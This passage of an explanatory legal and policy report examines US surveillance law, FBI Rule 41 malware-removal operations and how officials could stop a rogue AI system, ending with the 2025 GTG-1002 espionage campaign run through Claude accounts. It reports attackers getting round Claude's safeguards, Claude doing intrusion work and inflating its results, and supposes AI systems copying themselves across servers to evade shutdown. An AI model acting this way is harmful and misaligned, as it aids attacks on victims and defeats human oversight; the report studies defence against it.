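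Nakasone said the country needed some way to see what was happening on American networks, but that the NSA and Cyber Command need not be the ones to do it. He mentioned closer cooperation with companies and laws about providers knowing who their customers are as possible remedies. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand offered to help him get new powers. Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021) reports that in April he told another committee he was not seeking any.

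The White House had already turned down new domestic monitoring powers at the 12 March briefing, where the official's answer was "Not yet, not now". Internet providers, cloud companies and security firms could already see much of what the government couldn't, and the official thought monitoring by companies raised fewer civil-liberties concerns. The administration wanted to remove the obstacles to sharing information first. In 2022 Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents to CISA.

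### A slow warrant or an unknown customer

Nakasone's account suggested that warrants took too long. But Zero Day's *Mind the Gap* notes that in an emergency the FBI can monitor a foreign-intelligence target inside the country for up to seven days before getting a court order. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's general counsel, replied that investigators still need probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They often don't know who rented the server. Gerstell knew of no case in which anyone had used the emergency power for this kind of investigation.

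Gerstell proposed letting the FBI, Homeland Security or the NSA examine a single suspicious American internet address without a warrant for up to 72 hours. Officials could use what they found only to decide whether foreign hackers were using the machine, and would have to delete it after a set time. An anonymous expert on the surveillance court said this would bypass the probable-cause rule, which exists for good reason. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, asked what would happen if the address turned out to belong to a presidential campaign.

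Senator Ron Wyden pointed out that the government had missed the SolarWinds hackers inside nine of its own agencies, where it could legally monitor everything. This is a good reason to doubt that wider powers would have exposed the campaign, but it doesn't really answer Gerstell, whose proposal was for following up a suspicious address that investigators already had. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

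Under an older plan, a senior civilian official from Homeland Security would also have served as a deputy director of the NSA and could have directed the agency in real time against attacks coming from inside the country. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, wrote that the Obama White House approved the plan, but nobody put it into effect.

The blind spot may also be smaller than Nakasone suggested. Web Policy's *The NSA's Domestic Cybersecurity Surveillance* (2015) explained that the NSA believed it needed no warrant to search traffic on the internet's main cables for the technical signatures of intrusions. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity, the ECPA, Carpenter, and Government Transparency* cites a 2022 newspaper report that the government was buying bulk records of which computers connect to which. Outsiders can't tell how much such records reveal, so they can't easily judge whether the government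 needs new powers.

### What the NSA may collect, and from whom

The rules depend mostly on who the target is and where they are. Outside the United States, the NSA works mainly under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The agency needs no court order to collect a foreigner's communications from a foreign network or break into a foreigner's server in Frankfurt, and no judge reviews its choice of target. It must still follow procedures that the attorney general has approved.

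Collection inside the country generally falls under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Congress added section 702 to it in 2008 to deal with foreigners abroad who use American companies' services. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification. It sets out how agencies will choose targets, protect information about Americans and search what they collect.
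2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year.
3. The NSA chooses individual targets without going back to the court. Each must be a non-US person whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad.
4. The government directs an American communications provider to help collect the target's communications.

Section 702 allows surveillance of foreigners abroad even when the server they use is in Virginia. It could have helped against Hafnium if analysts already had good reason to believe that a foreigner abroad controlled a particular account. It did not let them search an American server to find out who was using it, and the hackers had made themselves look like ordinary customers.

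For a target inside the United States, officials need an individual order under Title I, an older part of the act. With the attorney general's approval, they apply to the surveillance court and name the target, or describe it if they don't know the name. They must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the account or place they want to monitor. They must also state what they are looking for, how long they need and how they will limit the collection of Americans' information.

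The attorney general can authorize some surveillance for up to a year without a court order. The surveillance must target only channels used exclusively by foreign powers, or technical signals from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. That might include equipment in an embassy, but it is very unlikely to include a server that a spy has rented under a false name.

### Section 702 after the 2026 debate

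Section 702 has been repealed, but collection under it continues. Congress extended its April 2026 expiration date by ten days and then by another 45, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) reports that a last attempt to extend it failed in the House on 11 June. Section 702 was repealed the next day under the law's own terms.

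The surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. A provider that refuses to help can still challenge the government in the surveillance court, which can hold it in contempt if it disobeys an order. Gerstell told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily remove.

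In November 2026 the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing to renew section 702 before the new Congress arrived. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Privacy advocates have long wanted a warrant requirement, because section 702 also collects the messages of Americans in contact with foreign targets.

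If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual Title I order for each new target once the current certification ends. An ordinary criminal gang is not a foreign power, so the government might then be unable to use this kind of surveillance against one that rented American servers from abroad. The FBI could still open a criminal investigation. In June, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

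### Where an AI system fits

These laws are about people and organisations. FISA defines a "person" as an individual, group, entity, association, corporation or foreign power. A "US person" is, broadly, a citizen, a permanent resident, an American company or an association made up largely of Americans. No statute or published court decision appears to establish whether an AI system can be a surveillance target in its own right.

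Everything that follows about AI is therefore inference. A model is neither a US person nor a foreigner abroad, and the word "entity" probably doesn't cover software that nobody owns. Officials would most likely treat the system as something a person is using and ask who holds the account, and the water-utility attack shows how much depends on the answer.

| Who holds the account | Likely legal route to the system's traffic | Main difficulty |
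|---|---|---|
| The Ohio software company | The company's consent, or a criminal warrant for the FBI | The NSA may not target the company under section 702 |
| A foreign state, through a front company using American servers | Section 702 while it lasts, or an individual FISA order | Officials must first connect the account to foreigners abroad or to the state |
| A foreign customer of a data centre abroad | Executive Order 12333 | An American customer would have more protection |
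| Nobody that investigators can identify, on American servers | A criminal warrant, or the provider's voluntary help in an emergency | FISA needs a foreign power or its agent, and there may be none |

In the last case, the system is dangerous because no person directs it, but that also removes the legal basis for foreign-intelligence surveillance. Investigators might first suspect Russia and get an order on good evidence. If they then found that no person was directing the system, they would have trouble renewing the order.

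A criminal warrant would probably be easier to get. It requires probable cause that the account holds evidence of a crime, and investigators don't have to know who committed it. Tampering with a city's chlorine looks like a crime from the outside, so a judge could reasonably sign the warrant. The provider can also examine its own machines, so the NSA's limited ability to monitor American networks would matter less here than it did in the SolarWinds hack.

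A rogue AI that copied itself from one rented server to another without harming anyone would be a harder problem, because no victim would call the FBI. Lawfare explains that the criminal surveillance laws require some connection to an investigation and don't allow general monitoring of private networks for attacks that nobody has yet identified. If the AI changed machines every few minutes, the slow warrants Nakasone complained about would also matter much more, because investigators might need a new request for each new provider.

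Under section 702, the NSA can still target a foreigner abroad who has lost control of their AI agent on an American server. The agency could probably collect the owner's communications with the cloud account. It is less clear whether the agent's traffic to a victim in Ohio would count as the owner's communication, since the owner neither wrote it nor knew about it.

### Checking who rents the servers

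On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. This was two months before Nakasone's testimony, and the Biden administration presented the order as one of its main responses to the rented-server problem.

The Department of Commerce took three years to publish a proposal. By then, President Biden's 2023 order on AI had added a second task, reporting on foreign customers who train powerful models. The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (KYC stands for "know your customer") covered both tasks. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the main duties for providers would be to run a programme that checks and records the identity of foreign customers, and to certify it to the department every year. Providers would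 also be responsible for foreign companies that resell their services.

A separate section would let Commerce take "special measures" against particular countries or foreign persons by restricting or forbidding their accounts. Providers and their resellers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. This requirement would cover only training, so a provider would not have to report someone who copied a finished model onto a rented machine and ran it there.

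Alperovitch liked identity checks because they could push foreign hackers onto servers abroad, where the NSA can break in without going to the surveillance court. They would also avoid a fight in Congress over domestic spying. Providers would bear the cost, and Zero Day noted that small companies would struggle most. The checks also raise a privacy problem, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking Americans for identification too. They wouldn't stop hackers who hijack a server from a customer who has already passed the check.

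As of late 2026, Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, published by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, still treats it as pending. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports but left the 2021 order in place.

The government has instead attached customer checks to its controls on advanced chips. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets some chips go to China only if the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The House has also passed a bill on remote access to controlled chips by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. These measures are meant to limit China's access to computing power, and the FBI could not use them to find out who had rented an ordinary server in Virginia.

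Identity checks would help most in the version of the water-utility attack that uses a false name and a stolen card. A provider that checked documents might have refused the account, or at least kept a record for investigators. But the proposed rule is aimed at foreign customers, so an account that passed as American might escape the closer check.

Alperovitch's argument is also weaker for a rogue AI system than for a spy. Moving a spy's server abroad lets the NSA watch it, which is often what the agency wants. With a rogue system, the urgent task is to turn it off, which an American provider can do in minutes. The NSA could more easily see a system in a foreign data centre, but the United States might have to ask another government, or a company with no duty to help, to shut it down.

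## Court-approved FBI operations inside infected computers

FBI agents can enter an American computer with a warrant from one judge, while the NSA has to meet strict conditions before it can follow an attacker onto one. Since 2021, agents have used such warrants to delete malicious software from thousands of privately owned computers and routers, usually before telling the owners. If a rogue AI system broke into computers across the country, the FBI would probably seek the same kind of warrant.

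### What Rule 41 allows

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure sets out how federal agents get search warrants, usually from a magistrate judge. Before 2016, a magistrate judge could generally approve searches only within their own federal court district, one of 94 in the country, so a botnet spread over 40 districts might have required 40 warrants. If a suspect hid their location with Tor, agents could not tell which district to apply in.

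The FBI ran into the second problem when it took over Playpen, a child-abuse site on Tor, and sent visitors' computers a program that revealed the computers' internet addresses. Several courts later held that the warrant was illegal because the judge had no power over computers outside the district. *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024) reports that the courts generally let prosecutors use the evidence anyway because the agents had acted in good faith.

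The Justice Department had already asked for a rule change in 2013. In government papers released to Privacy International (2020), officials described the proposal as a "court-supervised framework" for investigating botnets and crimes involving anonymity software. The Supreme Court sent the amendment to Congress in April 2016 (Congressional Research Service, *Digital Searches and Seizures*, 2016), and it took effect that December.

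A judge in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can now approve a remote search of computers elsewhere in two situations. The first is when someone has used technical means to hide the location of the computer or the data. The second is when agents are investigating a violation of the computer-damage section of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the damaged computers are in five or more districts. "Damage" includes any impairment to a system's integrity, and the FBI holds that installing malware on a machine qualifies.

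To get a warrant, an agent must swear to facts that show probable cause to believe the computers contain evidence of a crime or were used to commit one. The warrant must describe precisely what agents will search and seize. If the application meets these requirements, the judge has to grant it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets*. The judge hears only from the government. Agents then have up to 14 days to carry out the search.

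FBI agents must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, and an email can be enough. The judge can let them delay notice if it might lead to destroyed evidence or otherwise seriously endanger the investigation. The first delay is normally limited to 30 days after the search, though the judge can allow longer if the facts justify it.

### The web-shell removal of April 2021

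The FBI first used this power to clean victims' computers on a large scale after the Exchange hacks. In March 2021, owners removed web shells from thousands of servers, helped by Microsoft's fixes and a joint FBI and CISA warning. A scan on 31 March found that hundreds of web shells remained. Each had its own file name and location, which made it hard to find, and the FBI doubted that most of the remaining owners would manage to remove theirs.

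An FBI agent therefore asked a magistrate judge in Houston for permission to do it for them. The application, which prosecutors released with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), listed the location of each web shell and named eight districts where the servers appeared to be, three more than the rule requires.

The agents connected through the hackers' own back doors, called web shells. They entered each web shell's password, copied the file as evidence, and then sent a command through the web shell that made the server delete only that file. The FBI had already tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code.

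The warrant barred the FBI from copying anything except the web shells or altering how the servers worked. The FBI did not install Microsoft's fixes or look for other malware, so a hacker who had already planted a second back door could still get in. According to the Justice Department (2021), the operation covered only one early hacking group's web shells, although several groups had exploited the same flaws.

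The judge took four days at most to approve the operation, and may have taken a few hours. Duo's *FBI Uses Warrant to Remove Webshells From Compromised Exchange Servers* reports that the FBI applied on 9 April and asked for a 14-day period starting that day. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code* dates the operation from about 9 to 13 April, while the FBI's own notice gives only 13 April. But the FBI did not apply until 38 days after Microsoft announced the hacks.

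The agents had permission to keep the operation secret until 9 May, but the department announced it on 13 April. The FBI emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to pass the message to the rest.

Iftimie, a former national-security official at the Justice Department who later became a lawyer at OpenAI, wrote in *No Server Left Behind* (2021) that this was apparently the first time the department had used criminal law to enter victims' machines on a wide scale and remove malware. In earlier operations, agents had mostly taken over the criminals' command servers. Against the Coreflood botnet in 2011, they replaced those servers with their own, which sent a command to stop the malware whenever an infected computer contacted them for instructions, though owners could opt out.

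The government had not yet said publicly who was behind the Exchange hacks, and the warrant didn't depend on it.

### The operations since 2024

The FBI's next big targets were home and office routers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had hijacked old Cisco and NetGear models and sent its traffic through them, so that its attacks on American infrastructure seemed to come from nearby. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* explained that agents would find infected routers by sending the botnet's own commands, tell the malware to delete itself, and block the routers from communicating with the botnet. An owner could undo the blocking by restarting the router, but the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warned that this left the router open to reinfection.

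Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, ran Flax Typhoon's botnet, which also included cameras and video recorders. The FBI took over the company's control servers and used them to send disabling commands to the infected devices. The hackers tried and failed to stop this by flooding the FBI's own servers with traffic, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

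Accounts differ on the military's part in that operation. Schneier on Security's *FBI Shuts Down Chinese Botnet* (2024) quotes a news report that the FBI, the NSA and Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force coordinated it. In its announcement, the Justice Department credits its own offices and the FBI with leading the domestic work, and mentions the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force only for co-writing a security advisory.

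PlugX was a spying program that another Chinese group had planted on Windows computers. The French security company Sekoia.io found commands that made it delete itself, and the FBI tested them before using them in the United States, the Justice Department reported.

In April 2026, the FBI acted against Russian military intelligence, the GRU, in Operation Masquerade. A GRU unit had changed the settings on TP-Link routers so that some users who tried to reach services such as Outlook were sent to fake versions that stole their passwords. According to the Justice Department, the FBI sent the routers commands to collect evidence, restore the settings and block the GRU's means of access. MeriTalk noted that officials did not say how many routers they had reached.

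Other operations in 2026 relied partly or entirely on seizing the attackers' servers and web domains. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes a March operation against Aisuru and three other botnets whose operators sold flooding attacks. In August, officials seized domains belonging to Sality, a botnet whose infected machines passed instructions to one another without a central server. CrowdStrike, a security company, tricked the network into cutting off its own machines, according to Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026). The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) covers a November operation against malware that helped ransomware gangs get into victims' computers.

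| Operation and date announced | Machines | Legal basis | Foreign partners | Did the attacker return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, January 2024 | Hundreds of US routers | Rule 41 warrants, on the five-district ground | None named | Not reported |
| Flax Typhoon, September 2024 | More than 200,000 devices worldwide | Court orders in Pennsylvania | France | Counter-attacked during the operation; later return not reported |
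| PlugX, January 2025 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Nine warrants in Pennsylvania | France, which led | Not reported |
| Aisuru and three others, March 2026 | More than 3 million devices worldwide | Seizure warrants for domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure | Canada, Germany | Not reported |
| Masquerade, April 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states | Court authorisation in Pennsylvania | Unnamed | The same GRU unit had lost a botnet in 2024 |
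| Sality, September 2026 | More than 11 million devices over 23 years | Domain seizures | Europol, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania | CrowdStrike considers the botnet irrecoverable |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | Over 100 servers cleaned; at least 25,000 computers infected since 2018 | Warrants and domain seizures | Operation Endgame, a multinational police effort | Too early to tell |

GRU Unit 26165 is the clearest example of an attacker returning. In February 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had neutralised a network of hundreds of routers controlled by the unit. The unit also hijacked the TP-Link routers, starting in 2024 at the latest, so it either already had other routers when the FBI took the first network away or soon found more.

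The figures also measure different things. The PlugX total counts the machines that the FBI cleaned, while the totals for Aisuru and Sality count every device that the botnets infected, most of which US agents never accessed. Edgar pointed out that the Volt Typhoon operation cleaned only American routers, although the botnet was worldwide, and expected the hackers to find or build another botnet.

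### Is deleting software a "seizure"?

Edgar, a former White House privacy official, thinks the FBI should be able to do this work but objects to its using criminal warrants, because the agents are repairing innocent people's computers and the foreign hackers will almost certainly never face trial. The judge decides only whether there is probable cause and has no duty to ask whether the plan will work or what might go wrong. Edgar also worries that if a criminal warrant lets agents delete any code that is evidence of a crime, they could use one to remove encryption software from people's phones should Congress ever outlaw strong encryption.

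The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures and requires warrants to specify the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The framers wanted to prevent general warrants, which had let British officials search almost anywhere. The Volt Typhoon warrants covered infected Cisco and NetGear routers anywhere in the country, and neither the judge nor the FBI knew who owned them all. Schwarz had already argued in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* that the 2021 operation had a questionable legal basis. Rule 41 allows agents to "seize or copy" information remotely but doesn't mention deleting it.

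The government argues that deleting the malware is a kind of seizure. It reasons that agents could lawfully have carried the routers away because hackers used them to commit crimes, and that a remote command the owner can reverse is much less intrusive. In the Volt Typhoon affidavit, the FBI agent cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* to argue that the owner's innocence makes no difference. As for the requirement that a warrant specify what will be searched or seized, the warrants identified the malware exactly, and a router without it could not respond to the commands.

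The last point is a good one, since a precise technical description can identify a machine more reliably than a street address. *Zurcher* is weaker support because it let the police search an innocent newspaper's office for evidence but did not involve altering the owner's property. None of the cleaning operations seems to have led to a published ruling on the question, perhaps because people whose routers still work have little reason to sue. The Conversation's *The FBI is breaking into corporate computers to remove malicious code* noted that it is also unclear who would pay if a deletion damaged someone's computer.

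Iftimie defended the 2021 operation on narrower grounds. Under Justice Department regulations, agents should prefer less intrusive methods than a search warrant when dealing with uninvolved third parties, but how urgently someone needs protection is also a factor. Many of the remaining victims were small firms that the FBI could not reach quickly.

Edgar would replace these warrants with a law written specifically for such operations. It would cover only devices hijacked from innocent owners, and the operation could not interfere with the devices' normal functions or copy other data. Judges could get independent technical advice, and the government would have to report back on what happened. The law would cover a router that a rogue AI system had hijacked, but not a server it was renting.

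### Which warrant fits a rogue AI system?

Agents could not easily use the five-district ground for a rented server, because nobody has damaged the machine. It is doing what the provider rents it out to do, even if the name on the account is false. Agents would go to the provider instead.

- To stop the system, they would ask the provider to suspend the account.
- To find out what the system was and who started it, they would get an ordinary search warrant for the contents of the account. That gives them copies but doesn't turn anything off.
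- To take control of the server from an unwilling customer or provider, they would need a seizure warrant.

The March 2026 botnet case is the best example of a server seizure. Investigators from the Pentagon inspector general's office used seizure warrants against virtual servers, domains and other infrastructure. The botnets had attacked many targets, including the Defense Department's network. The Justice Department thanked Amazon Web Services, Google, Oracle and DigitalOcean for their help but did not specify what each had done. Canadian and German police acted against the people who ran the botnets on the same day. If an AI system had no owner, police would have nobody to pursue, and stopping it would depend entirely on the seizure.

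In the water-utility attack, a seizure or suspension would work against both the foreign front company and the account with no identifiable owner, since both use American servers. The Ohio company could agree to let agents in. If the server were abroad, the FBI would need help from foreign police, as it did from the French in the PlugX operation. The utility's own computers wouldn't require a Rule 41 operation either, because its engineers would presumably welcome help.

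Remote cleaning would be useful if the system had broken into many computers without their owners' knowledge. A large model needs far more memory and processing power than a home router has, so a rogue system would probably run copies of itself on hacked company servers and use routers to disguise its traffic. Planting software on those machines would count as damage, and they could easily be in five judicial districts.

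Agents could still have trouble relying on the computer-damage section, because every offence in it requires a person to have intentionally caused the damage or intentionally broken into the computer. Early in an investigation, they could reasonably suspect an unknown human hacker, but if they later learned that no person was responsible, they might struggle to renew the warrant, as with a FISA order. Renewal could matter, since the PlugX operation needed nine warrants. If renewal failed, the ground for hidden locations might help, as it doesn't mention the computer-damage section, but agents would still need evidence of some crime.

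The other difficulty is technical, because a copied AI model might have no delete command that an outsider could send. The FBI removed web shells, router malware and PlugX through controls that the hackers had built into them. Without such controls, agents would have to find another way into each machine and test it, while the system might notice them and move. Flax Typhoon's operators had time to organise a counter-attack, and an AI system could react faster.

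### What deletion would destroy

A web shell is a small file, so the FBI could copy it before deleting it and lose little evidence. Much more of the evidence about an AI agent would be on the machine where it ran. The agent's instructions and record of commands could show whether a person had ordered the attack. The model weights could show which model it was and whether someone had modified it. Some of this evidence might exist only in working memory, which is lost when the machine shuts down. Restarting a router likewise erased the Volt Typhoon malware.

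Deleting the account could stop the attack but also make attribution impossible. The provider would do better to cut the machine's network connection first, save its disk and memory, and only then shut it down. This takes little time on a virtual machine. If the model runs on a developer's servers, investigators would also need the developer's logs.

The warrant for the web-shell operation banned agents from copying anything except the malicious file, which protected the privacy of innocent owners. A warrant modelled on it would be too narrow for a company server hijacked by a rogue AI system. Agents would need a warrant that also covered the AI system's files and logs but still excluded the company's email.

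### Hours against weeks

Courts approved these operations quickly. In the Volt Typhoon case, an FBI agent swore to the affidavit by telephone on 6 December 2023, and the judge found probable cause during the same call. Agents with good evidence could probably get a warrant within hours in an emergency.

These operations took months or years to prepare. More than six months separated the first public warning about Volt Typhoon from that phone call. The network company Lumen identified Flax Typhoon's botnet in July 2023, about 14 months before the takedown was announced, and European police had worked on Sality since 2017. Some of the delay was probably deliberate, because agents can learn a lot by watching a botnet. But they also had to find the machines and test their commands on every type of device. A rogue AI system that changed servers every few hours would not leave them enough time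 to do this.

The 2021 warrant listed every web shell, so agents would have needed a new warrant if the hackers had moved their files. The later Volt Typhoon warrants instead described the malware and how agents would recognise it, and let them identify infected routers as they went. A judge could partly solve the same problem for a rogue AI system by approving a similar description of its software. Agents could then pursue the system through hijacked American machines for 14 days without returning to court each time it moved, as long as its software remained recognisable.

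On rented servers, the FBI's speed would depend on the provider, and waiting for a court order, if the provider insisted on one, would add at least several hours. In its cyber strategy of September 2026, the FBI made court-authorised operations central to its work and warned that AI tools were shortening the time intrusions take. It could avoid some of the delay by agreeing in advance with the largest providers on how to isolate a machine and preserve its memory, so that they would start doing both as soon as an agent phoned.

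## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude accounts

In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic found that hackers were using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies, and it closed their accounts, which required no warrant. Anthropic judged that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, which makes them the closest real counterpart to the foreign front company in the water-utility attack. Most public information about the response comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a hearing on 17 December 2025.

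### What the agents did

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. The group got round Claude's safeguards and used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the intrusions failed, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successes.

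A human operator chose each target, and software the group had built divided the work among many copies of Claude. The copies mapped the target's network, looked for flaws and exploited them. Where that worked, they collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

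Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. People decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In a summary, Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told the House hearing that one operator with Claude could do the work of a ten-person team.

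Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Claude was a tool in this campaign and not a rogue AI system, because the people running the campaign picked the victims and approved the attacks. Prosecutors could therefore charge people who had criminal intent.

### How Anthropic responded

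According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first hostile activity it later confirmed. An automated monitoring system flagged the activity, and staff then investigated. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham said the group was well resourced and had worked hard to hide what it was doing.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators traced the operation and closed accounts as they found them. The group had used a network of many accounts, but neither the report nor the testimony gives a number. During and after the investigation, the company:

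- warned affected organisations "as appropriate";
- contacted the authorities, without saying publicly which ones;
- gave technical evidence to partners, including other AI developers with which it had sharing agreements;
- improved its systems for detecting similar attacks.

It published its report on 13 November, about two months after noticing the campaign.

Neither the report nor the hearing record describes a response by any particular agency. Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic. Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Another member asked what Homeland Security and CISA can see when someone misuses AI in this way, and Graham did not know.

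The agencies may still have acted. Graham runs a research team, so he may not have known whom the company's investigators had spoken to, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies often keep such work secret. But Anthropic took all the publicly known steps that disrupted the campaign. In its letter inviting the company to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) acknowledged Anthropic's "central role" in detecting and disrupting this activity.

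Closing accounts one by one warns the operators that someone has found them. Leaving the accounts open would have let investigators learn more, as the FBI does when it watches a botnet for months, but the attacks would have continued. Anthropic appears to have made this choice itself. If an agency had wanted more time to watch, it would have had to ask the company quickly.

The bans also could not remove the hackers from networks they had already entered. In one intrusion, Claude created a new user account on the victim's system as a back door. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams. To shut those teams out, the victims would have had to find and close the back doors, perhaps with help from CISA or the FBI.

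### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has attacked them. He added that the hackers used ordinary tools that defenders could already detect. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks the AI had really speeded up, or how often people had stepped in.

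No victim had publicly supported Anthropic's account either. In Information Age's *World’s first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*, the analyst Jeremy Kirk accepted that AI would let attackers work on a larger scale but wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected a commercial motive. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes his reply to a senator worried by the report, who he said was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

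Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. He also told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". People had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and they reviewed Claude's work before it moved to the next step.

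Anthropic and its critics agree that people built and supervised the system. They disagree about how much Claude added to what ordinary hacking software could already do, and Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to settle the question. Later events give stronger support to Anthropic's broader warning. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, activists used Claude in an attack that stole more than 150 gigabytes of data from Mexico's government. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company without a human attacker.

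The evidence that China was responsible is also mostly private. Klein said that the operators' infrastructure and behaviour resembled those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that their targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Graham testified that Anthropic was highly confident in its conclusion. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

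Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could have built their own system. She suggested they wanted to be noticed. Hackers can easily fake office hours, so the technical similarities are probably the better evidence, but outsiders can't check them. Officials who received the private evidence could judge it themselves and compare it with intelligence that Anthropic didn't have.

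### When a foreign state gives the orders

If Anthropic is right that China was behind the campaign, the government has powers that it might lack against an AI system acting on no one's behalf. The NSA can spy on the operators abroad, despite the limits on its collection inside the United States. China is also one of the four states whose cyber campaigns Congress has expressly allowed the military to disrupt.

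That military power covers campaigns of attacks on the American government or people, and it is unclear whether this campaign qualifies. Magaziner described it as an attack on US organisations, and another witness at the hearing said the targets were across the United States. Graham's written testimony called them "foreign governments and global companies". Anthropic has not published a list of the targets. Government lawyers would also have to decide whether stealing information is an "attack" as Congress meant the word.

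These powers could help the government find the operators and disrupt their computers in China, but Anthropic would not need them to close a Claude account. Cyber Command would have no reason to break into an American company's servers to stop an account that the company was willing to close, and doing so would raise the difficulties of military action in the United States.

If the front company in the water-utility attack ran its agent through Claude accounts, someone would need to trace the attack to Anthropic and tell its staff which activity to look for. Anthropic could then close the accounts before anyone knew that a foreign state was behind them. Identifying the state would matter more afterwards, because the operators could open new accounts or switch to another company's model. Stopping them for longer might require intelligence work, diplomatic pressure or a military operation abroad.

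### What officials can see

The utility might have trouble discovering that an AI system was involved. In the 2025 campaign, Claude's commands ran through hacking tools on other machines. A victim's logs would probably show the addresses of those machines and what the tools did, but not that a model had chosen the commands. Anthropic could see the instructions people gave Claude and its answers.

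Egan and Nie (2026) write in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities. They point out that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it happened on a service that the company's investigators monitor. If hackers download a model's weights and run it on their own machines, its developer can't see what they do with it.

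Graham also said that Anthropic could detect the hackers and tell the government because they had used an American model on American infrastructure. If Chinese models became good enough for this work, the hackers could switch to them, and Anthropic would no longer see what they were doing. Even on its own service, Anthropic may not be the first to find an attack. Lawfare credits an outside firm with discovering the attack on Mexico's government.

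Proposals made in 2026 would give officials more information in different ways:

| Proposal | How it would work | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
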